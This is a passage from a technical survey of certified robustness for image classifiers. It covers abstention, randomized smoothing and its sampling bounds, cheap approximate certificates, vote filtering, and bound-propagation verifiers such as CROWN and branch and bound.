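| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.1 | 99.5% | 20.4% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.5 | 99.6% | 38.1% | 34.4% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.1 | 97.4% | 35.1% | 2.8% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.5 | 97.0% | 39.8% | 14.0% |

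The second detector also moves the image towards a larger margin and uses the distance travelled. On the ViT-B/16 transformer at ε = 0.1, it refused all attacks and 3.6% of clean images, while A²D, an earlier detector without guarantees, refused 89.5% of attacks and 11.2% of clean images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, ContraNet, another earlier detector without guarantees, missed 12% of attacks but refused only 9% of clean images, about a third as many as the new detectors.

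Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack that gives the wrong label as large a margin as possible. On ImageNet at ε = 0.1, 12.6% of its successful examples got past the simpler detector and 1.0% got past the second one. Training the classifier on attacked images reduced unnecessary refusals. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, the second detector's refusals of clean images fell from 93.6% to 32.2%.

### The costs of refusing

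An attacker can force a refusal with a smaller change than is needed to cause an error. In the two-input example, changing the original classifier's label at (1, 0) takes a move of 0.5, but a move of 0.25 reaches the band. In general, if the certified radius at an input is R, the classifier still answers after any change smaller than R − ε/2, because the certified radius falls by at most the distance moved. An application that needs an answer every time must therefore use R − ε/2 instead of R.

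Attackers may also interfere with training. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) added 1% manipulated data to the training set so that a hidden pattern in the input would prevent certification. The attack reduced the certified share of predictions by up to 95 percentage points.

Refusals lose correct answers even when there is no attacker. On 18.6% of CIFAR-10 test images, the GloRo Net predicted the right label but could not certify it. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) finds that, for two classes, greater robustness always reduces performance on unperturbed inputs, however we choose the abstention region. A region that lies entirely in a gap between classes would be an exception, because it contains no unperturbed inputs.

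A classifier that refuses inputs also needs a fallback to handle them. Zhang and colleagues suggest human review for content moderation, a second identity check for access control and a safe stop for a self-driving car. At ResNet-50's refusal rate for ε = 0.5, about a third of ordinary images would need the fallback. Lorenz and colleagues point out that a fallback often has limited time or money, so an attacker who triggers it constantly can make the whole system slow or unreliable.

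### Attacks in unpredictable directions

Refusing to answer can gain much more than a factor of two against a different kind of attacker. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) considers changes to a network's features, the numbers in its last hidden layer. A small change to an image can move these features a long way. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the attacker can move them any distance, but only along a random line.

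They prove that every classifier that always answers has a vulnerable class. For almost all inputs of this class, an attacker who can move the input any distance along a random line can change its label with a probability of nearly 1/2 or more. To see why, take an enormous ball around the origin. At least one label fills no more than half of it, so a random point in the ball has a different label with a probability of about 1/2 or more. The direction from an input of that class to a random point is itself random, so a random line reaches a different label about as often.

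This argument does not apply to a classifier that can refuse to answer, because it need not label every point. Balcan and colleagues study a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example if that example is within a distance τ in feature space, and refuses otherwise. Suppose every training example with a different label is at least r away, with τ much smaller than r. In n dimensions, a random line is very unlikely to pass within τ of any of them. With m training examples, the probability is at most of order m·(cτ/r)^(n−1), where c is a constant.

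In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 512 features, this attack succeeded on every image against a linear classifier that always output a label. One version of the nearest-neighbour classifier, trained with labels and with outliers removed, had a 4.8% error rate under attack and abstained on 3.3% of clean images.

Tramèr's theorem does not contradict this result, because a classifier that recovers the correct label without refusing would have to search back along the attacker's line, which it does not know. The guarantee therefore depends on the attacker being unable to choose the direction. It does not certify an l2 or l∞ ball of images, where an attacker can search for the change that moves the features in the most damaging direction.

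### Returning several labels

An input near the boundary between "leopard" and "jaguar" may have no certified label, even though every other label is ruled out. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) reduces refusals by returning a set of labels in such cases. A classifier is top-k robust at x if the set of its k highest-scoring labels is constant on the perturbation ball around x.

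For a fixed k above 1, this is not a weaker requirement than ordinary robustness. Suppose three labels have scores of 10, 5 and 4.9, and each score can change by at most 1 in the ball. The first label is certain to stay on top, but the second and third can swap places, so the classifier is top-1 robust and not top-2 robust. Leino and Fredrikson therefore accept an input if it is top-k robust for at least one k up to a limit K. (Their formal definition lets k vary within the ball, but their construction certifies a single k for the whole ball.)

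The classifier certifies a set of k labels if each label in the set leads every label outside it by more than the Lipschitz bounds allow that lead to shrink. It returns ⊥ only if this fails for every k up to K. A variant called affinity robustness permits only sets of labels that the designer has approved in advance, such as different kinds of tree.

The midpoint argument still gives a weaker global guarantee. If two inputs within ε of each other have certified sets for radius ε/2, both sets consist of the highest-scoring labels at the midpoint, so one contains the other. The regions for {leopard} and {jaguar} must still be more than ε apart, but between them the classifier can return {leopard, jaguar} instead of ⊥.

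Leino and Fredrikson compared the requirements at an l2 distance of 0.141. EuroSAT contains satellite images in ten land-use classes, and Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. For sets of labels, "certified accuracy" means that the certified set contains the correct label.

| Dataset | Requirement | Certified accuracy | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | one label | 74.9% | 20.4% |
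| EuroSAT | up to 3 labels | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | one label | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | up to 5 labels from one approved group | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | up to 5 labels | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | one label | 22.4% | 63.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | up to 5 labels | 27.7% | 44.7% |

Part of the improvement comes from the easier definition of success, but many of the sets on EuroSAT are reasonable descriptions of the image. The ordinary network rejected 39% of the images labelled "highway", and the relaxed network certified 72% of these, often with sets such as "highway" and "annual crop" for a road through fields. On CIFAR-100, 78% of the certified sets fell within one of the dataset's 20 groups of related classes, although training had not used these groups.

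Jia and colleagues use randomized smoothing to certify a weaker property, namely that one particular label stays among the top k. In their evaluation, that label is the true one, which a user does not know. Leino and Fredrikson point out that we could instead take the smallest certified radius among all k labels, but this is again top-k robustness for a fixed k, with the same problem of labels swapping places at the bottom of the set.

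## Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any base classifier, because it certifies a second classifier built from it. A Lipschitz certificate needs a bound on the network itself, and useful bounds usually require specially built or trained networks. Let f be the base classifier, and let η be random noise whose d coordinates are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g gives an input x the label that f is most likely to give x + η. Lecuyer and colleagues used this method to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues then derived the largest radius around x within which the label probabilities alone guarantee that g's label stays the same.

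Let p_c(x) be the probability that f gives x + η the label c. Although f jumps at its decision boundary, p_c is continuous, because moving x shifts a smooth Gaussian density across the fixed region where f outputs c. For example, if f changes its label at 0 on the real line, the label on the right has probability Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The label probabilities are therefore continuous scores, but g still jumps where the two largest are tied.

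### The worst half-space

Suppose there are two labels, and f gives x + η the label A with probability p_A > 1/2. An attacker moves the input to x + δ. Since we know only p_A, we need the lowest probability of label A at x + δ + η among all classifiers that give x + η the label A with probability p_A.

At a point z, the noise density centred at x + δ divided by the density centred at x is

exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)).

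This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. The worst region for A consists of the points with the smallest ratios, which form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Any other region with the same p_A leaves out part of this half-space and includes an equally probable part outside it. Exchanging the two parts preserves p_A but lowers A's probability around x + δ. Statisticians call this argument the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

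To have probability p_A, the half-space must extend a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) beyond x in the direction of δ. Its edge is closer to x + δ by ‖δ‖, so the probability of A there is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This probability exceeds 1/2 whenever ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so the certified l2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). No larger radius follows from p_A alone, because the base classifier could be the half-space. If f is linear, smoothing doesn't change its labels, and the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary.

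With more labels, let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. It can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), so the radius is

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.77σ. The two-label formula gives 0.25σ because it assigns all the remaining probability to one other label.

The threshold can also differ from 1/2. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies safety filters that flag an input if its smoothed probability of being unsafe exceeds a small threshold τ. A flagged input stays flagged within a radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)), where p_A is now the probability of "unsafe". For inputs that combine an image with text, the paper shows that separate certificates for the image and the text do not together give a joint certificate, and it extends the Neyman–Pearson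 argument to cover simultaneous changes to both.

### The Lipschitz proof

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same radius from a Lipschitz bound. It proves that Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

Let h be 1 where f gives the label c and 0 elsewhere, and let u be a unit vector. The derivative of p_c in the direction u is the average of h(x + η)·(u·η), divided by σ². If the average of h(x + η) is fixed at p, the same exchange argument shows that the derivative is largest when h(x + η) equals 1 exactly where u·η exceeds a threshold. The maximum is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule Φ⁻¹(p_c) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ.

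For any network, the difference between two transformed probabilities therefore changes by at most 2/σ per unit of distance. Dividing the difference between the transformed probabilities of A and B by this rate gives the radius that Cohen and colleagues found.

Without the transformation, the certificates would be much weaker. The probability p_c has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(σ√(2π)), because φ never exceeds 1/√(2π). At that rate, p_c would fall from 1 to 1/2 over a distance of about 1.25σ, so no certificate based on this constant could exceed that radius. With the transformation, the certified radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

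### The boundary of the smoothed classifier

Consider the two-input example at (1, 0) with σ = 0.5. A noisy copy has x1 > 1/2 with probability Φ(1), or about 0.841, and every such copy is "plus". The other copies are "plus" if they land above or below the "minus" wedge. To land above it, the noise must lower x1 by some amount a of at least σ and raise x2 by more than a. By symmetry, this has half the probability that both moves are at least σ, so it has probability (1 − Φ(1))²/2. Landing below the wedge is equally likely. In total,

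p_A = Φ(1) + (1 − Φ(1))² ≈ 0.867,

and the certified radius is 0.5·Φ⁻¹(0.867), or about 0.555.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so anyone who relies on it must also use that classifier to make the predictions. The base classifier's true radius at (1, 0) is only 0.5, and the certified ball includes (0.45, 0), which the base classifier labels "minus". The smoothed classifier labels that point "plus" because the base classifier labels about 52% of its noisy copies "plus". Smoothing moves the boundary on the horizontal axis from x1 = 0.5 to about 0.424, so the smoothed classifier's true radius at (1, 0) is about 0.576.

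### Estimating the probabilities by sampling

For a neural network, p_A has no usable exact formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by counting votes:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common label as the candidate A.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from this count.
4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, return A with the radius that follows from the bound. Otherwise, abstain.

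The second step needs fresh copies because a class may win a small vote by luck, and counting those votes again would overstate its support.

The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. If A gets k of n votes, the bound is the value of p at which the probability of k or more votes is exactly α. The bound exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α. At (1, 0) in the example, about 86,650 of 100,000 votes would be "plus". With α = 0.001, the bound is then about 0.863 and the certified radius is 0.547, slightly below the 0.555 given by the exact probability. With only 1,000 votes, the radius would be about 0.48.

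Sampling also limits the radius when the vote is unanimous. If all n votes are for A, the bound p satisfies pⁿ = α, so p = α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. The limit applies even if f gives every input the same label and the true radius is therefore infinite. Cohen and colleagues round the figure to 4σ, but certifying 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes 24 million.

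The failure probability α applies to each input separately, even one that an attacker chose, because every certificate uses fresh noise. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and Gaussian noise, both of which computers only approximate.

Predicting a label without certifying a radius needs far fewer noisy copies of the input. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, while a certificate took 110 seconds. The prediction procedure abstains when the two leading labels have similar numbers of votes, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. As with the classifiers in the previous section, an attacker can cause abstentions without leaving the certified radius.

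### Noise, accuracy and denoising

The certified radius is proportional to σ for a given p_A, but more noise makes images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers at several noise levels and chose the best one for each radius.

| Radius | Best σ | Largest radius possible at this σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 67% | 49% |
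| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.91 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 3.81 | 44% | 12% |

The paper also reports 19% at radius 2 and lists σ = 0.5 for it. A radius of 2 is above the limit for that noise level, so the 19% result must come from a larger σ.

Noise also favours labels whose regions surround those of other labels. In the two-input example, the base classifier labels (0, 0) "minus". With σ = 2, at most 41% of the noisy copies fall in the "minus" wedge, so the smoothed classifier labels this input "plus", even if we estimate the vote shares exactly.

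The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certified radii are useful only if the classifier recognizes noisy images. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical length of 28, far larger than the certified radii. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report that sampling certified the correct label with a radius above zero for 63.4% of CIFAR-10 images when the network had trained on noisy images and for 8.4% when it had not.

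Salman and colleagues improved training by attacking the smoothed classifier. At each step, they searched for a nearby image that lowered the correct label's average probability over several noisy copies, then trained the network on noisy versions of that image. Attacking the base classifier instead gave noticeably lower certified accuracies. At an l2 radius of 0.5, their method raised certified accuracy from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10, or to 63% with additional data, and from 49% to 56% on ImageNet. The attacks affect only the training, so the certificates are as valid as before.

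Another approach removes the noise before classification. A diffusion model is a network trained to recover images from noisy versions at many noise levels. We can set it to the level that matches σ, use it to denoise each noisy copy in a single step, and pass the result to an ordinary classifier. The two networks together form the base classifier f, and the radius formula is unchanged because the theorem assumes nothing about f. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used this method in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) and certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 without training either network for the purpose.

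That figure is higher than any ImageNet result at radius 0.5 in the 2026 comparison by Lin and colleagues, which did not include diffusion denoising. UCAN is the best method in that comparison that counts votes on real noisy images, with 58.9% on ImageNet and 78.4% on CIFAR-10. It adds different amounts of noise to different coordinates, so it certifies an ellipsoid instead of a ball. Its figures are comparable with the others only if the stated radius is the ellipsoid's shortest half-axis.

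Smoothing certifies more ImageNet images than Lipschitz networks do, but it takes much more computation per image. At radius 1, the Lipschitz network LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images, while Cohen and colleagues certified 37% with smoothing in 2019.

### Why l∞ radii shrink with dimension

Changing all d coordinates of an input by ε moves it an l2 distance of ε√d, so a certified l2 radius R guarantees an l∞ radius of only R/√d. For R = 0.5, the l∞ radius is about 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10, where d = 3072. On ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels, it is 0.33/255, less than one brightness step.

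Other kinds of noise cannot do much better. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise that is independent in each coordinate, with the same symmetric, continuous distribution of variance σ². With two labels, they prove that the certified l∞ radius is at most

σ/√(2d(1 − p_A)).

For p_A = 0.99 this bound is 7.1σ/√d, about three times the 2.3σ/√d that Gaussian noise certifies. The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the coordinates. Raising every coordinate by ε raises the sum by εd, but the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d, so an ε of order σ/√d can change the vote. Uniform noise between −b and b in each coordinate does worse, with an l∞ radius below 2b/d for any p_A.

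Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove a lower bound on the noise variance that holds for any noise distribution, including one with dependent coordinates. If the noise certifies an l∞ radius of ε for every base classifier whenever the leading label's probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than some fixed amount, then its variance must be at least of order ε²d in 99% of the coordinates. This is because a permitted shift that noticeably changed the noise distribution would also change some base classifier's votes. The distribution must therefore stay nearly the same under shifts of length ε√d in many perpendicular directions, which takes a lot of noise in total.

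They conclude that dividing the Gaussian l2 radius by √d is almost optimal. This holds for the radius's dependence on dimension, but the constants leave room for improvement. For ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and a lead of 0.5, their explicit bound requires noise of only about 0.09 per coordinate (root mean square), while Gaussian smoothing needs σ ≈ 2.6.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) shows that the limit comes partly from using only the probability of the correct label under noise. A method with only this information cannot reach useful accuracy at l∞ radii that shrink more slowly than 1/√d. More information about the base classifier can improve the certificates, but one algorithm that collects it is 100 times slower.

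Higher dimension does less harm when the extra pixels come from higher resolution. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images remain recognizable under more noise. Averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels turns a 224 × 224 image into a 56 × 56 one and divides the noise level by 4. A classifier that averages first can therefore tolerate four times as much noise on the larger image as on the smaller. Its l2 radius R and √d are both four times as large, so the l∞ radius R/√d stays the same.

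### Cheaper certificates with weaker guarantees

Running the network tens of thousands of times per image is too slow for many uses, and several methods from 2026 avoid most of these runs. Laplace-bridged smoothing, by Lin and colleagues, runs the network once on the original image and computes how its internal features change with the input. It treats this dependence as linear, which makes the scores under noise approximately Gaussian. It then approximates the label probabilities by a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Sampling from this distribution takes little compute, and the method applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to 100,000 samples. Certifying an ImageNet image took 10.8 seconds instead of 123.5, and on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, the time for one CIFAR-10 network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4.

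The confidence bound covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. Lin and colleagues prove that two of the distributions in this chain are close when the scores vary little, but their bound contains an unspecified constant. They also do not subtract approximation error from the radius.

Their results suggest that this error can be very large. For a CIFAR-10 network without noise training and σ = 0.5, the method certifies 75.2% of images at radius 1, which requires p_A to be at least Φ(2), or 97.7%, for each of them. Direct sampling could confirm a majority for the correct label on only 8.4% of images. If both results come from the same network, as the description of the experiment implies, the bound on p_A is wrong for at least two thirds of the images. The method therefore guarantees nothing about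 the smoothed classifier, either for individual inputs or on average.

The two-input example shows how the linear approximation can fail. At (−5, 0), the score s is flat, so a linear approximation predicts that noise never changes the label. If 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the certified radius would be 3.81σ, or 19 for σ = 5. In fact, only 64% of the noisy copies are labeled "minus", which justifies a radius of 1.8.

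In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the original image. They correct its errors with conformal calibration on a separate set of M images. For each image, they subtract a sampled lower bound on the label's probability from the surrogate's prediction. They choose an offset at least as large as a share 1 − γ of these differences, with a small adjustment for the size of the set. If a new image comes from the same source, its difference is equally likely to have any rank among the M + 1, so it exceeds the offset with probability at most γ. Subtracting the offset from the surrogate's prediction therefore gives a valid lower bound on p_A for most new images.

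This guarantee holds only on average over inputs. In the main experiments, the bound may fail with probability 25%. Park and colleagues allowed the same 25% for ordinary sampling, but there the chance of error is at most 25% on every input, and more samples can reduce it. With RRISE, the bound may be wrong every time for a quarter of all inputs. If only half of all inputs get a positive radius, up to half of those radii could be invalid.

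RRISE's guarantee also does not cover inputs that an attacker has changed, because they no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration images. The radius is certified for the smoothed classifier, but the deployed system returns the surrogate's label, which can change inside the certified ball.

On unattacked images, RRISE closely matched sampling with 10,000 copies. On CIFAR-10, it certified 70.3% of images with the correct label at some positive radius, compared with 70.9% for sampling. Preparing the surrogate takes so much computation that RRISE uses less computation overall than sampling only after 50,000 to 100,000 images, or about 200,000 if the sampling method stops early on easy images.

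*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes proxy certificates that do cover attacked inputs, although again only on average. A test that takes little computation, such as checking whether the network's highest score exceeds a threshold, approves or rejects each prediction. A false approval occurs when an attack within distance r has changed the label and the test still approves the prediction. The guarantee is that the expected share of all inputs with false approvals is at most α.

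To allow for attacks, Zargarbashi and colleagues add noise to the inputs and apply the smoothing bound to the false-approval rate itself. In one version, guaranteeing α = 5% for r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5 requires calibrating to a false-approval rate of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or about 2.7%, on noisy versions of clean images. The 5% is an average over inputs and calibration sets, so the rate can be higher for a particular class of images or a particular calibration set.

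On ImageNet at these settings, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 evaluations certified 70.1% of predictions, whether or not they were correct. The proxy alone approved 56.1% with 51 evaluations, 50 of them to choose the label. Using the proxy first and full sampling only for rejected images approved 72.4% with an average of 829 evaluations. This combination still has only the average guarantee, because full sampling never checks the images that the proxy wrongly approves.

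### Discarding some of the noisy copies

A system may discard noisy copies that are unrealistic or that the network classifies with low confidence, and count votes only among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that putting the resulting vote share into the usual formula can certify a ball that contains a decision boundary. The smoothing theorem's proof applies to the probability of a fixed region under Gaussian noise, but a share of the retained votes is such a probability divided by the probability of being retained, which also changes as the input moves.

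In one example, the input is a real number, σ = 1, and a confidence filter keeps only noisy copies below −1, which get label 0, or above 1, which get label 1. By symmetry, the decision boundary is at 0. At the input −0.1, label 0 has 57.6% of the retained votes, and the usual formula gives a certified radius of 0.19, although the boundary is 0.1 away.

A stricter filter increases the error. If the filter keeps only copies below −3 or above 3, label 0 gets about 90% of the retained votes at −1/3, so the formula gives a radius of 1.28. Khilji and colleagues prove that, for any vote share between 1/2 and 1, some filter puts the boundary arbitrarily close to the input. Therefore, no positive radius computed from the vote share alone is valid for all filters.

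The remedy is to count discarded copies in the total. At −0.1 in the first example, 18.4% of all copies are retained with label 0 and 13.6% with label 1. The formula for two competing labels then gives

½·(Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = 0.1,

the exact distance to the boundary. This correction works for every fixed filter, needs no additional network evaluations and leaves the predictions unchanged, because dividing all the counts at one input by the same number does not change which label wins.

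The usual formula remains valid for shares of the retained votes if the filter keeps a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The cube of images with all pixel values between 0 and 1 is convex, so a system may discard copies outside it. It may also clip their values to that range, since clipping is part of the base classifier. Confidence filters often keep sets that are not convex. In a case study of AuditVotes, a published filter of this kind, Khilji and colleagues found inputs whose label changed inside the radius computed from retained votes.

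## Bounding and searching a neighbourhood directly

A verifier can also work with the original network, without adding noise or limiting its Lipschitz constant. For a fixed distance ε, it computes the minimum difference between the label's score and each other label's score over the perturbation ball, or a lower bound on that minimum.

### Intervals

The simplest bounding method, interval propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every value the network computes. In an l∞ ball of radius ε around an input x, the i-th coordinate ranges from x_i − ε to x_i + ε. If a layer's inputs have intervals with midpoints c and half-widths r, the outputs of Wx + b have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU replaces negative limits with zero. Bounding a whole ball takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice.

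At (1, 0) in the two-input example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε. For ε up to 1/2, h1 and h2 are therefore at least 1 − 2ε, so s is at least

2(1 − 2ε) − 1 = 1 − 4ε.

This proves the label "plus" only for ε < 0.25, half the true l∞ radius. The lower limit for h1 requires x2 = −ε, and the lower limit for h2 requires x2 = ε. No input attains both limits, but the bound allows for both because each unit's interval is computed separately. At (0, 2), h2 stays at zero, so there is no such conflict and intervals give the true radius of 1/2.

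### Linear bounds

We can track how the units depend on each other by writing each one as a linear function of the inputs. In the ball around (1, 0), neither x1 + x2 nor x1 − x2 is negative for ε ≤ 1/2, so h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2. When we add them, x2 cancels and s = 2·x1 − 1, which is at least 1 − 2ε. This is positive for every ε < 0.5, so linear bounds give the true radius.

They are exact here because both units are stable, meaning that the input to each ReLU keeps its sign throughout the ball. Suppose instead that a ReLU's input u ranges from l < 0 to w > 0. The output h = max(0, u) of this unstable unit then satisfies

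h ≥ 0, h ≥ u, and h ≤ w(u − l)/(w − l).

In the plane of u and h, these inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (w, w). It is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and w. Replacing the graph with the triangle is sound because it only adds possible values.

CROWN and similar methods use the triangle's sides to carry a linear bound backwards from the output to the input:

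1. Write the label's lead over a rival as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each unstable unit's output with a line. If its weight in the sum is positive, use the lower bound αu, for some α between 0 and 1. If the weight is negative, use the upper side of the triangle. Stable units need no approximation.
3. Express each u through the outputs of the previous layer, collect the terms, and repeat step 2 for that layer.
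4. At the input, the lead is at least a·x + b for some vector a and number b. In an l∞ ball around x0, the smallest value of this expression is a·x0 + b − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a's entries.

For an l2 ball, the last step uses the l2 norm of a instead. The same procedure, applied layer by layer, gives the limits l and w for each hidden unit.

The "minus" input (0, 0) shows how the approximation loses precision. The lead of "minus" is 1 − h1 − h2, and for ε = 0.4 the inputs to both units range from −0.8 to 0.8. Both outputs have negative weights, so we use the upper side of the triangle, h ≤ (u + 0.8)/2. The lead is then at least

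1 − (x1 + x2 + 0.8)/2 − (x1 − x2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.2 − x1,

which can be as low as −0.2. The true minimum is 0.2, so the label is constant but this bound cannot prove it. In general, the three methods reach these l∞ radii:

| Input | Intervals | Linear bounds | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The choice of α in step 2 also affects how tight the bound is. At (1, 0.6) with ε = 0.45, the first unit is always positive and the second is unstable, so s is at least (x1 + x2) + α(x1 − x2) − 1. The minimum of this bound is −0.3 with α = 0 and 0.1 with α = 1, and the latter proves the label "plus". Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the α-CROWN method can adjust these slopes by gradient ascent and stop at any time without losing soundness.

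### Encoding the whole network as constraints

To obtain the exact minimum, we can describe each unstable ReLU with a variable z that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ u, h ≤ wz, and h ≤ u − l(1 − z).

If z = 1, the constraints force h = u, and if z = 0, they force h = 0. These constraints, the linear equations for the layers and the limits on the input together describe exactly what the network can compute in an l∞ ball. A mixed-integer programming solver can then minimize the lead. Letting z take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle again, so the solver's first approximation is the relaxation from the previous section. With k unstable units, there are up to 2^k settings of the z variables. Tight limits l and w help because they show that more units are stable, and stable units need no z.

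An exact method must also treat ties correctly. Ladner and colleagues explain that in the competition's format, a specification describes the counterexamples, and the network is robust if none exists. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) breaks ties in favour of the label with the smallest index, so a rival label replaces the original if it scores higher, or if it scores the same and has a smaller index.

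In the two-input example, the classifier labels ties "minus". At (1, 0), a counterexample is an input with s ≤ 0, and the closed ball of radius 1/2 contains one, (1/2, 0). At (0, 0), a counterexample is an input with s > 0, and the closed ball of radius 1/2 contains none, although s reaches 0 at its edge. Linear and mixed-integer programs allow only non-strict inequalities, so encoding s > 0 as s ≥ 0 would return (1/2, 0), which still has the label "minus". The verifier can instead maximize s and compare the result with zero according to the tie rule. It can also count every tie as a violation, which is sound but rejects some robust balls.

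### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers divide the problem themselves instead of giving all of it to a general solver. They choose an unstable unit and consider separately the inputs where u ≤ 0, which gives h = 0, and those where u ≥ 0, which gives h = u. The relaxation is exact for that unit in both cases. At (0, 0) with ε = 0.4, the search goes as follows:

| Case | Lower bound on the lead of "minus" | Result |
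|---|---|---|
| whole ball | −0.2 | split on x1 + x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 0.2 | proved |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | −0.2 | split on x1 − x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0.2 | proved |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 0.2 | proved |

The three proved cases cover the ball, so every input in it has the label "minus".

A case also restricts the inputs, but the backward pass does not account for this restriction unless we add it. Suppose a case contains only the inputs x ≤ 0 from the interval [−1, 1], and the backward pass shows that the lead is at least 0.5 − x. The minimum of this bound over the whole interval is −0.5, but it occurs at x = 1, outside the case. For any β ≥ 0, βx ≤ 0 within the case, so the lead is also at least 0.5 − x + βx. With β = 1, this bound is 0.5 everywhere, which settles the case. β-CROWN gives each split a multiplier like β and adjusts the multipliers together with the slopes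 α. This avoids running a linear programming solver for every case.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these steps:

1. Attack the network to look for a counterexample.
2. Compute linear bounds and improve the slopes α. If every rival's bound is positive, report that the label is constant.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable unit and split the problem in two.
4. Bound many cases in parallel on a graphics processor, adjusting α and β.
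5. Discard the cases with positive bounds and split the others again, until no case remains, a counterexample appears or time runs out.

Once a case fixes the sign of every unstable unit, the scores are linear in the inputs and the best choice of β gives the exact minimum. The search would therefore end after at most 2^k cases if the verifier computed these minima exactly. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, along with the tight limits it has computed for the units.

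It also uses cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that the true values satisfy but some points of the relaxation do not. In the ball around (0, 0), |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| is at most 2ε, so h1 + h2 ≤ 2ε. For ε = 0.4, this inequality is enough to prove, without splitting, that "minus" leads by at least 0.2. In 2025 the developers added a procedure that removes parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the developers found that this more than halved problem size and running time on networks that control physical systems.

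### What convex relaxations cannot express

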